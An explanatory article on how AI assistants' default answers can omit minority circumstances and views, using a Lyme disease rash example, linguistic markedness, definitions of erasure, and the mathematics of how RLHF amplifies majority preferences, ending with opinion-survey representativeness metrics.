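# Whose experience an AI assistant's default answer describes: how minority perspectives are left out, and how this is measured

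## What it means for a default answer to leave people out

A default answer is the answer an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives when neither the user nor the operator (the company that builds the assistant into its own product) has specified an identity, a viewpoint or an audience. Many questions contain no information about the person asking, but the answers still rest on assumptions about the reader's country, age, body, income or beliefs. They fit readers who match those assumptions better than readers who do not.

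Researchers study default answers to find out whose experience they describe and how well they serve everyone else. A minority group here is any group whose circumstances or views differ from what is treated as normal in a given setting, usually because it has fewer members. This includes racial and sexual minorities and, depending on the setting, religious people, older people, conservatives, disabled people and people outside the West.

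### One question about a rash

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people get from ticks, and its first sign is often a rash around the bite. An assistant asked "What does an early Lyme disease rash look like?" might give the familiar description of a red, circular patch that spreads outwards, often with a clear ring that makes it look like a bull's-eye.

According to *Lyme disease*, a page Britain's NHS last reviewed in June 2025, the rash may look pink, red or purple on white skin, but on brown and black skin it can be harder to see and may look like a bruise. A Black reader with a bruise-like mark could therefore reasonably conclude from the assistant's description of a red ring that the mark is something else. That mistake could delay treatment. Antibiotics work better the sooner a patient starts them, and delay makes later joint, nerve and heart problems more likely.

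For most patients, the reply gets the colour right. Gould, Willis and colleagues (2025) report in *Differences in Lyme Disease Diagnosis among Medicaid and Medicare Beneficiaries, United States* that more than 90 percent of the Lyme cases with a recorded race in US surveillance data are in White people. The data include only recognised cases, so the true share may be lower. An answer can therefore be accurate for nine in ten readers and still mislead the tenth.

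Medical records suggest that non-White patients with Lyme disease already fare worse. For *Time to Diagnosis and Treatment of Lyme Disease by Patient Race*, Starke, Rebman and colleagues (2023) studied 1,395 patients at a specialist clinic in Maryland. Black patients waited a median of 35 days for appropriate antibiotics, compared with 7 days for White patients. Among patients who had the rash, the medians were 26 and 4 days. Only 43 of the patients were Black, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Gould and colleagues found a similar disparity in a much larger set of insurance data. Among children on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, the infection had already spread through the body in 28.2 percent of non-White cases and 15.9 percent of White cases. Gould and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, think this is partly because the rash is harder to see on darker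 skin, and partly because of differences in behaviour and knowledge of the disease.

Interviews suggest how this happens in a consulting room. For *Perspectives on Lyme disease among persons of color in the United States*, Duench, Gould and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen people, only three of whom were diagnosed from the rash. One recalled a doctor objecting, "I see nothing on your skin." The sample came largely from social media and support groups, and several of the researchers work for Pfizer, which is developing a Lyme vaccine. None of this evidence involves AI, but it shows that describing a rash as it looks on a different skin color can plausibly delay a patient's diagnosis, whether the description comes from an AI or another source.

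The bull's-eye, the best-known description of the Lyme rash, is a separate problem because it misses most patients of every colour. *Lyme Disease with Erythema Migrans and Seventh Nerve Palsy*, a 2019 case report on an African-American man, states that the rash lacks this pattern in about 80 percent of US patients in affected areas. *Lyme Disease Rashes*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, includes photographs of solid red ovals, a bluish patch with no clear centre and a rash with a crust in the middle.

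A published test on a related subject suggests that current assistants do omit skin tone. Kulinski, Lim and Rozen (2026), in *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, put six prompts about skin cancer to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot in late August 2026. Three prompts asked for a description and a picture of a cancer, and three asked for the standard surgical treatment. Two plastic surgeons rated the treatment answers between 3 and 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but no answer to any prompt took skin tone into account. Every picture from ChatGPT and Gemini showed white skin, and Claude and Copilot declined to draw any. Skin cancers in people of colour often appear on the palms, soles and nail beds, but only Claude mentioned melanoma under a nail. The study is small, with one answer per prompt from each assistant, so it does not show how often the omission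 occurs, but it shows that surgeons can rate answers as largely accurate even when all of them leave out skin tone.

### Where the default comes from

To build an assistant, developers first train a base model only to predict text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training moves these probabilities towards the frequencies in an enormous body of writing. If most descriptions of the Lyme rash call it red, a well-trained base model will usually call it red. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this kind of training pushes a model to write like the people who wrote its training text, roughly in proportion to how much of it they each wrote.

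A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on requests paired with suitable replies. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. In preference training, human raters then judge which of several answers is best, and developers adjust the model to produce the kind of answer that the raters, or a second model trained to imitate them, rate highest. Sorensen and colleagues object that such methods aim at an average preference and treat disagreement between raters as noise, which may disadvantage minority views.

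The answer about the rash can assume light skin without anyone having chosen that assumption. The assumption can come from the text, and the raters may well share it and so leave it uncorrected.

### Unmarked categories

Linguists call the assumed form "unmarked" and its counterpart "marked". Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson introduced the distinction in the 1930s (Haspelmath 2006, *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*). Trubetzkoy applied it to pairs of sounds in which one has a feature that the other lacks, and Jakobson extended it to meaning. The Russian word *oslica* means a female donkey and is marked for sex. *Osël* is unmarked, so it can refer to male donkeys or to donkeys in general. English *bitch* and *dog* work the same way. In Jakobson's account, the unmarked word leaves sex open rather than meaning "male".

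The sociologist Wayne Brekhus credits the linguist Linda Waugh with extending the idea in 1982 to social pairs such as blackness and whiteness, or homosexuality and heterosexuality. An unmarked social category is the group people assume when nobody names one. Many people who hear "a nurse" picture a woman, which is why the phrase "male nurse" exists. Times Higher Education's review of *Taken for Granted*, a book by the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, gives the example of "women's soccer", which has long been used alongside plain "soccer".

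In grammar, Jakobson's unmarked word leaves the attribute unspecified, whereas a socially unmarked phrase only appears to, because the audience fills it in. "A Lyme rash" leaves skin colour open, but "a red Lyme rash" in effect specifies one, though it looks like a plain description of the disease. The NHS's wording avoids this by naming white skin as well as brown and black, so that no skin colour is treated as the default.

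Haspelmath would drop the terms "marked" and "unmarked" altogether. He counts twelve senses of "marked" in linguistics and argues that plainer words, above all "frequent" and "rare", are usually better. His objection has some force for studies of AI, because two of those senses, rare in texts and rare in the world, differ in the rash example. The bull's-eye is the stock description but the less common presentation, and a model that learns from text learns how often each form appears in text. Still, "frequent" does not quite replace "unmarked", since it leaves out that people feel no need to name the assumed group.

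Which group needs no label depends on the setting, and a group that needs none in one language can be a minority in another. *StereoTales* (2026), a multilingual test for stereotypes in generated text, fixed a separate unmarked origin and religion for each prompt language before running its comparisons.

### Opinion, appearance and circumstance

Studies of default answers often speak of "representation" as if it were one property. At least three different properties go by that name.

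An answer can match some people's opinions more closely than others'. If a user asks whether the state should ban a practice, the reply may be closer to the views of liberals than of conservatives, or of Americans than of Indonesians. Researchers usually test this by giving a model survey questions and comparing its answers with those of human respondents.

Generated text also includes people with particular identities. A story about a surgeon gives the surgeon a name, a sex and perhaps a religion. Researchers count who appears and examine how they are portrayed. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that words such as "heritage" and "culture" were typical of the self-descriptions that models wrote for non-White characters, so these characters are present in the text, but with their ethnicity emphasized.

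Finally, advice can leave people out by overlooking their circumstances. The rash question, for example, doesn't call for an opinion or need to mention anyone, but the answer fits some bodies and not others. Similarly, tax advice may suit only people with salaried jobs, and travel advice only people who can climb stairs. To test advice, a researcher needs to know the correct answer for people in each situation, which surveys and head counts don't provide.

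Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others. A model could reproduce Black Americans' answers to an opinion poll almost perfectly and still describe every rash as red. It could include wheelchair users in many of its stories and still have one of them go up a staircase. The skin cancer test by Kulinski and colleagues covers two of the three, since the pictures concern appearance and the written answers concern circumstance.

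### When an omission counts as erasure

Every answer leaves out nearly everything, so omission alone is not grounds for complaint. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that separates wrongful omissions from ordinary ones in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language. It defines erasure as the de-emphasis of a target in an object of analysis that ought to reflect a body of base knowledge, judged against an alternative that does less to reproduce certain background conditions. Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify all six components.

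| Component | What it specifies | In the rash answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the text plays down | The look of the rash on brown and black skin, and the people who have such skin |
| Object of analysis | Where the analyst looks | The text of one default answer |
| Background conditions | A social, historical or past pattern that the text should not repeat | Teaching materials with few images of the rash on Black patients, and later treatment for those patients |
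| Base knowledge | The information the text ought to reflect | General medical knowledge, including what the NHS publishes |
| Alternative | A text that reflects the same knowledge and repeats the pattern less | The same description plus a sentence on darker skin |
| De-emphasis | How the actual text falls short of the alternative | It leaves darker skin out and gives "red" as the colour of the rash |

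Changing one component can change whether an answer counts as erasure. Suppose the user had pasted in a leaflet that mentioned only pale skin and asked for a summary. The base knowledge would then be the leaflet, so a faithful summary would not erase anyone, even if the leaflet itself did. Liu and colleagues make the same point about summaries that omit a person's nationality when the source never gave it.

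Whether an error counts as erasure depends on the background conditions. The familiar reply misleads the large majority whose rash has no bull's-eye, and it misleads dark-skinned readers about colour. The definition treats these errors differently because a pattern of unequal teaching and treatment lies behind the one about colour. No comparable pattern is evident behind the bull's-eye error, which looks like an ordinary inaccuracy. Some readers will find this unsatisfying, since the bull's-eye error may well mislead more people, but the definition is not meant to rank errors by how many people they mislead. Someone who denies that the background pattern exists, or that it is unjust, will see no erasure in the answer. Liu and colleagues accept this and call the judgment inherently normative.

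Researchers most often skip the alternative. Few of the nine earlier papers on erasure that Liu and colleagues reviewed state what a better output would have been. One paper compared how likely a model is to name each country, in sentences such as "I am from …", with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the two should match, and why the standard should not be, say, the countries the model's users come from. The alternative is easy to state for the rash, because the NHS has already written it in one sentence, but much harder for a question like "What gives life to the body?", on which whole traditions of thought disagree.

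The rash example is also unusual in that one answer is enough to establish the omission. A single story about a female nurse does not leave out male nurses. There is reason for concern if every nurse in a thousand stories is female, a pattern that can only be found by counting.

Whether erasure harms anyone is a separate question. Researchers commonly divide the harms of algorithms into allocative harms, where a person loses a resource such as a job or a loan, and representational harms, which affect how people see a group or themselves. Erasure is usually representational. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that most definitions cover only what an outsider can observe and leave out what happens in people's minds, including the narrowing of the options a person considers. This fits the reader with the bruise-like mark, who stops considering Lyme disease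 and may then get treatment late, which is a material loss. Showing that the delay actually happens would take a study of readers as well as an inspection of the text.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Fixing a default answer that leaves people out also requires a goal. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could fairly represent a varied public, each with different requirements.

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question together. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Researchers score partial success as coverage, the share of distinct human viewpoints on a question that a response represents.

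The definition suits contested questions best. How a rash looks on dark skin is a fact that applies to fewer people rather than a minority view, but an answer can still describe both cases and say to whom each applies. Sorensen and colleagues concede that someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, that a badly chosen range of views produces false balance, and that the format requires long answers.

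Distributional pluralism is a property of a model and cannot be judged from a single answer. A model has it, relative to a population *G*, if for any prompt it is as likely to give each answer as the members of *G* are. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, called samples. If 10 percent of *G* hold a view, a distributionally pluralistic model expresses it in 10 percent of samples. This is the right property for simulating a survey.

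A model that gives only the majority view in 90 percent of its answers and only the minority view in the other 10 percent does little for a person with a question. Most readers ask once, so they get one view and don't learn that there is another. A reader would have to ask seven times, in fresh conversations, for a better than even chance of seeing the minority view, and 22 times for a better than 90 percent chance.

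Copying the population's proportions works even worse for advice. Suppose one reader in ten has dark skin, and a model asked about a rash describes only how it looks on dark skin in a random tenth of its answers and only how it looks on light skin in the rest. The description then fits the reader in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of conversations, compared with 90 percent if the model always described light skin. The rate falls because some light-skinned readers now get the wrong description, and they outnumber the dark-skinned readers who now get the right one. An answer that described both would give every reader the right description.

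Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to give answers that faithfully reflect a requested attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a set of values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can lead to stereotypes, because "a Muslim answer" or "an older person's answer" leaves out much of the disagreement within those groups. Steering also leaves the default unchanged, so the user has to correct for it. A reader who writes "I have dark brown skin" may get an excellent description of the rash, but has to know beforehand that skin colour makes a difference, which the default description doesn't indicate.

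## How training turns the most common view into the default

A framing that is only slightly more common than the alternatives in what people write can end up in nearly every answer an assistant gives. Writers widen its lead by not labelling the usual case, and the assistant widens it further by favouring likely words. Preference training can widen it far more than either.

### Who writes the text, and what they leave out

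Much of the text that base models learn from is copied from the public web. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) studied one such copy, the May 2017 edition of the Common Crawl archive. It holds more than 630 billion words from almost 3 billion pages, mostly in English. The sites that contribute most to a later edition include publishers of patents, news and scientific papers, though travel blogs and personal pages also appear. The archive comes with no documentation of its contents, and Bailey and colleagues leave open whether men wrote more of it than women. People who write little online, or who write in another language, have little influence on its word frequencies, however many of them there are.

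Text would be a skewed record even if every group wrote in proportion to its size, because people seldom write down what they take for granted. Researchers call this reporting bias, and usually cite a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example that writers may not bother to call grass green, since everyone assumes it is. Plane crashes, by contrast, get far more mentions in the news than motorcycle crashes, which may well be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers in Google Books and Wikipedia mention colour less often for things with one typical colour than for things that come in several.

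The same habit can leave a minority almost absent from unlabelled text. Suppose nine in ten descriptions of a rash concern light skin and one in ten concerns dark skin, and that writers mention skin colour one time in ten when it is light and nine times in ten when it is dark. Of every 100 descriptions, 81 describe light skin without saying so, and only one describes dark skin without saying so. If a user asks about "a rash" without mentioning skin colour, and the model answers in the same proportions as unlabelled text, the answer fits dark skin 1 time in 82 rather than 1 time in 10. These numbers are invented, but a minority's share of unlabelled text shrinks whenever writers label it more often than the majority. The model may have learned the text about dark skin well, but most of that text follows a label the user did not type.

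Writers do label groups unevenly, though not quite as reporting bias predicts. In *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) start from an experiment in which speakers almost always called a lone blue banana "the blue banana" but never called a lone yellow one "the yellow banana". If gender works the same way, people should write "female carpenter" and "male nurse" but leave out the gender when it is the expected one. To test this, Ju and colleagues compared US labour statistics for 37 occupation words with the use of "male" and "female" in about 119 billion words of Reddit threads and 3 billion words of Wikipedia.

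An occupation's gender imbalance was barely related to how often writers mentioned gender. The correlation was 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The share of women in the occupation was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5 on Reddit but only a weak effect on Wikipedia. The Reddit pattern held for "male" as well as "female", so writers there attach both labels more readily to nurses than to carpenters.

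People seem to mention a worker's gender more when the job is associated with women, whether or not that worker's gender is unexpected. The idea of an unmarked category explains this better than frequency alone, since men in mostly male jobs go unlabelled more often than women in mostly female ones. Some of the labelling seems to come from hostility, though. Ju and colleagues hand-coded 80 Reddit threads and found more offensive language in those about jobs associated with women.

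Bailey and colleagues looked for a default person more directly, using word embeddings. These turn each word into a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Thirty words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", were closer to 36 words for men than to 38 words for women. The effect size was 0.465 standard deviations, which is medium by the usual conventions. The effect was smaller for 538 words describing character (0.286) and 252 verbs for what people do or have done to them (0.264). The words for men were about equally close to masculine and feminine traits, while the words for women were closer to the feminine ones.

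Word frequency does not explain this result, because words for men were not significantly more common in the archive than words for women. The convention of writing "he" for a person of unknown sex does not explain it either, since the difference remained when the researchers removed such words. The difference also appeared in embeddings made by another method and in a collection of biomedical text. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* adds race to the comparison. In English text, 59 percent of the traits it examined were associated with White men and only 5 percent with Black women.

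Models do not necessarily repeat every skew in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 amplified reporting bias, but PaLM and GPT-3, which were large for their time, came much closer to human judgements. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more cautiously that large models overcome the bias only to some extent. It also mentions that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals similarly fit the patchy information in what sighted people say.

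So a rare mention in text does not prove that a model is ignorant. It may know a fact and still not volunteer it.

### Picking the likeliest answer

An assistant assigns probabilities to the possible next words and must choose one. The simplest rule is to always choose the most likely word. Suppose the choice between two framings depends on a single word, and the model gives the first framing's word a probability of 60 percent and the second's 40 percent. Under this rule, readers always get the first framing, even though the model has learned the second almost as well.

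Assistants usually pick partly at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the 60/40 split is unchanged. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared, giving 36 to 16, or about 69/31. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the likelier word approaches 1.

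A temperature above 1 moves the split closer to even, but it also makes unsuitable words more likely, and the text soon becomes incoherent. Early words also affect the answer more than later ones. Once an answer has described a rash as red, the words most likely to follow are about light skin, so a small difference in probability at one point can determine what the whole paragraph describes.

### How preference training enlarges a majority

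Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard form of preference training. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) work out what RLHF does in theory when raters disagree.

Take one question with two possible answers, A and B, and let p be the share of raters who prefer A. RLHF usually describes such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, called its reward r. With exp(x) standing for e to the power x, the model says:

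p = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Rearranging gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Developers train the reward model to give answers scores that fit the raters' choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers' scores differ by 0 if raters split evenly between them, and by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, if raters split 60/40. Bradley–Terry also assumes that preferences are consistent, so people who prefer A to B and B to C tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

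Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with a high reward. If they did only this, it would give the answer with the highest reward every time, even if 49 percent of raters preferred the other one. It would also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the instruction-tuned model that the assistant started as. Write ref(A) for the probability of answer A in the reference model and π(A) for its probability in the model being trained. Training tries to maximise:

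average reward − β × KL(π, ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model is from the reference model. It is the average of ln(π/ref) over the trained model's answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a small β means a small penalty.

At the optimum, nothing can be gained by shifting a little probability from A to B or back. The value of a little extra probability on an answer is r − β ln(π/ref), apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. These values must therefore be equal:

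r(A) − β ln(π(A)/ref(A)) = r(B) − β ln(π(B)/ref(B))

Solving for the ratio of the two probabilities, and putting in the reward difference from above, gives:

π(A)/π(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Equivalently, as Slocum and colleagues state it, the probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer.

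According to Slocum and colleagues, β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. This exponent makes the most common view the default. The table shows the effect when the reference model is equally likely to give either answer.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share of answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
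| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With a 60/40 split and β = 0.1, for example, the ratio is 1.5 to the 10th power, so the model gives A about 58 times as often as B. At β = 0.01, even a 51/49 split leads the model to give A 98 percent of the time. If two raters in every hundred switched from A to B, making the split 49/51, the model would instead give B 98 percent of the time.

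Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that does not use a separate reward model, has the same optimum. The formula describes the optimum that training moves towards, but training may stop before reaching it, so a particular assistant may behave differently.

The majority in the formula is a majority of raters, whose preference may differ from that of most users or most of the people who wrote the training text. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90 percent of the time, but 60 percent of raters prefer B. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives B more than 86 percent of the time. If a modest majority of raters preferred descriptions of a rash that mention darker skin, training could make such descriptions the norm even though they were rare in the text. The formula predicts that answers become more uniform, but not which group they will suit.

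Training also treats a minority view the same way as a mistake. In the human preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of this was probably noise. If the 40 percent who chose B simply misread the question, everyone should want a model that gives A 98 percent of the time. But if B describes their own skin and they chose it for that reason, the same model will rarely give them the answer they need.

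### Two corrections

In ordinary RLHF, β does two jobs at once. It decides how closely the model must follow the reference model, and it decides how much variety survives. Raising β to 1 would stop the raters' majority from growing, but it would also tie the assistant closely to a model that developers are trying to improve. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. One part, with weight α, rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The other, with weight β, discourages answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The probability of an answer is then proportional to:

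ref(A)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. When α is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability, a 60/40 split among raters remains 60/40 in the trained model's answers.

Quality suffered at high values of α, so intermediate values gave the best results. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in their chat experiments and used α = 0.2 for their example stories. With those values, the formula would turn a 60/40 split into about 88/12, which is less skewed than 98/2 but still far from proportional.

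In tests on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, the version trained with DPO kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship when asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. The version trained with Soft Preference Learning wrote more varied stories. Raising the temperature of the DPO model also added variety, but its text degenerated into non-words much sooner than with Soft Preference Learning. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, Soft Preference Learning always gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature.

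On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts allowed, a model trained with the new method found a correct answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for ordinary DPO. With a single attempt it did slightly worse, at 1.2 percent against 1.4 percent, and ordinary DPO was usually ahead on easy and medium problems. Someone who asks only once may therefore be better off with the ordinary DPO model, even though its answers are less varied.

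Slocum and colleagues also collected 32 answers to each of 60 political statements. The stances varied more under the new method than under ordinary DPO. But they measured only how widely the stances varied, so a model could score well with a range of opinions that matched no actual population.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute the problem to the reference model. At β = 1 the exponent has no effect, but the reference probability still affects the result. If raters split 60/40 and the reference model already favours the majority's answer 90/10, the trained model gives that answer about 93 percent of the time, even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family does not help. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse"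 for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards the minority's preference. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the trained model does too, however many raters prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model very often favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model was more evenly divided. This could be a sign of collapse, but it could also result from differences in answer length, as the researchers acknowledge. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so a long answer is almost always far less likely than a short one, even when both express the same view.

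Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, drops the reference model from the objective and maximises the average of r(A) − ln π(A). The second term rewards variety, and at the optimum each answer's probability is exactly its Bradley–Terry share, so a 60/40 split in preferences stays 60/40 in the model's answers, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. They prove that no other penalty achieves this, apart from additions that don't change the result.

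In practice, the plain version made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, because it removed the reference model, which had also kept the text readable. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural it is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible answers can't score those strings reliably.

Xiao and colleagues then applied matching only to answers that are reasonably plausible under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for all others. Models trained this way produced readable text. The gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where 0 would be a perfect match. This gap measures only agreement with the reward model, so if the reward model misrepresents what a minority prefers, the assistant will copy the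 error.

Both corrections are meant to produce distributional pluralism, so even if they worked perfectly, a reader who asked once would see only one of the competing answers.

### Book reviews and contested questions

The derivation concerns raters' preferences between whole answers, which limits what it can explain. An answer about a rash could describe how it looks on light skin, dark skin, or both. If most raters prefer the answer that describes both, training will make nearly every answer do so. Answers will then vary less but rarely leave out dark skin, so a loss of variety between answers does not show that any single answer has become narrower. If none of the answers raters compare mentions dark skin, which can easily happen when the candidates are too similar, their choices contain no information about whether they would prefer one that did.

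The loss of variety itself is easy to find. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) define generative monoculture as output that varies less than the human writing a model probably learned from. They took 742 books with ten reviews each from Goodreads, had several models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review positive or negative. They then counted the books whose average was above 0.95, where 1 means every review was positive.

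| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, the same base model trained on sample replies | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, after RLHF | 82.1% |

The base model was close to the human reviewers, so the text alone does not explain the change. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the figure was 100 percent. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were trained on different data and with different methods, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to RLHF alone, but both show a large increase over the base model.

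Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is that people generally like positive text. Raters who like a friendly tone could make almost every review favourable, even for books that many readers disliked. If Wu and colleagues are right, the default here did not come from the most common opinion of each book.

Simple fixes helped only partly. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as one of ten named people lowered its figure from 82.1 to 58.1 percent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, with no other limit on word choice, cut the share of usable reviews from nearly all to about half. The narrowing was not always bad. In a parallel test on programming problems, the models used a smaller range of algorithms than people do, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human solution.

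A book review normally has to take one side, but an answer to a question can present several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the missing variety, because a tuned model combines into one long answer the useful content that a base model would spread over several short ones. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after tuning on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones.

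Two answers to the same contested question shared more vocabulary after tuning, with average overlap rising from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means identical vocabulary. But the tuned model's answers were also about eleven times as long. By GPT-4's classification, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the tuned model shifted markedly and consistently towards presenting both sides.

To find out whether tuning had removed anything useful, Lake and colleagues drew five base-model answers to each open-ended question and had GPT-4 judge how much of their content the tuned answer covered. Base answers that contained material the tuned answer lacked were usually unhelpful. In a further experiment, they showed the base model examples of the tuned model's answers, together with a summary of the answer they wanted. On average, the closest of its five attempts was nearly as similar to the tuned model's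 answer as two tuned answers are to each other. The summary gave the base model a lot of help, but the result suggests that tuning mostly selects from what the base model could already write.

This is consistent with the formula, because if most raters like answers that give both sides, preference training should make nearly all of the tuned model's answers do so. But when answers give both sides, their similarity is weak evidence that minority views have disappeared.

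The result depends on which answers count as useful. GPT-4, itself a product of preference training, decided which of the base model's answers were helpful. If it marked down an unfamiliar framing, the loss of that framing would have counted as quality control. Sorting answers into "yes", "no" and "both" also leaves out the view that the question is the wrong one to ask. Only five answers were sampled, so a view that the base model expresses in one answer out of ten will be missing from all five 59 percent of the time, and its loss then can't be detected.

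Later studies of variety do not necessarily test the claim. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, compared 16 answers to the same prompt with one another, which does not show whether each answer had become broader. A direct test would count the distinct views in a single answer from a tuned model and compare them with a list of views drawn from both people and the base model.

The list from people matters because merging can only preserve what the base model would have said. Lake and colleagues accept this and call gaps in the base model a crucial source of under-representation across cultures. In the invented example of the rash, only one unlabelled description in 82 concerned dark skin. At that rate, a set of five base answers would include such a description about 6 percent of the time, so a long answer that faithfully combined all five would usually omit it too.

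## Whose opinions and judgments an unprompted model matches

To compare a model's default answers with people's, researchers need questions that many people have already answered. Some are opinion poll questions, such as how much easy access to guns adds to gun violence. Others require judging a text, such as rating how offensive a comment is. The model is given the question and a list of lettered options, and "unprompted" here means only that the prompt names no identity.

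The prompt ends just before the letter of the answer. The researcher takes the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next word, rescales them to add up to 1, and treats the result as the model's spread of answers. A human group's spread is the share of its members who chose each option.

### The distance between two spreads of answers

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use one Reddit comment to show why comparing averages is not enough. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness on a five-point scale from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"). Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. If the points are equally spaced, both groups' averages lie halfway between B and C, even though the women disagreed with each other much more than the men did.

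The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares the whole spreads. Picture one spread as piles of earth standing on the options. The distance is the least work needed to turn it into the other spread, where work means the share of earth moved multiplied by the number of steps it travels. With K options in order, let P₁ be the share of answers at the first option in one spread, P₂ the share at the first two together, and so on, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the same for the other spread. Then:

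EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|, with k = K

Each term is the amount of earth that has to cross from one option to the next. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when one spread lies entirely at the bottom of the scale and the other entirely at the top. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

score = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

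Averaged over many questions, this is the representativeness score.

For the Reddit comment, Llama 70B gave the five options probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.01. The table shows the running totals from left to right, for both the model and the raters.

| | Up to A | Up to B | Up to C | Up to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
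| Difference, model and men | 0 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Difference, model and women | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The differences add up to 0.97 for the men and 1.45 for the women. Dividing by 4 and subtracting from 1 gives scores of about 0.76 and 0.64, so the model's answer is closer to the men's ratings. With four raters per group, the example only illustrates the calculation. If one of the two women who chose A had chosen B, the women's score would be 0.70, closing about half the gap.

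### OpinionQA

The score became a common tool through OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from 15 Pew Research Center polls for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. The models are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

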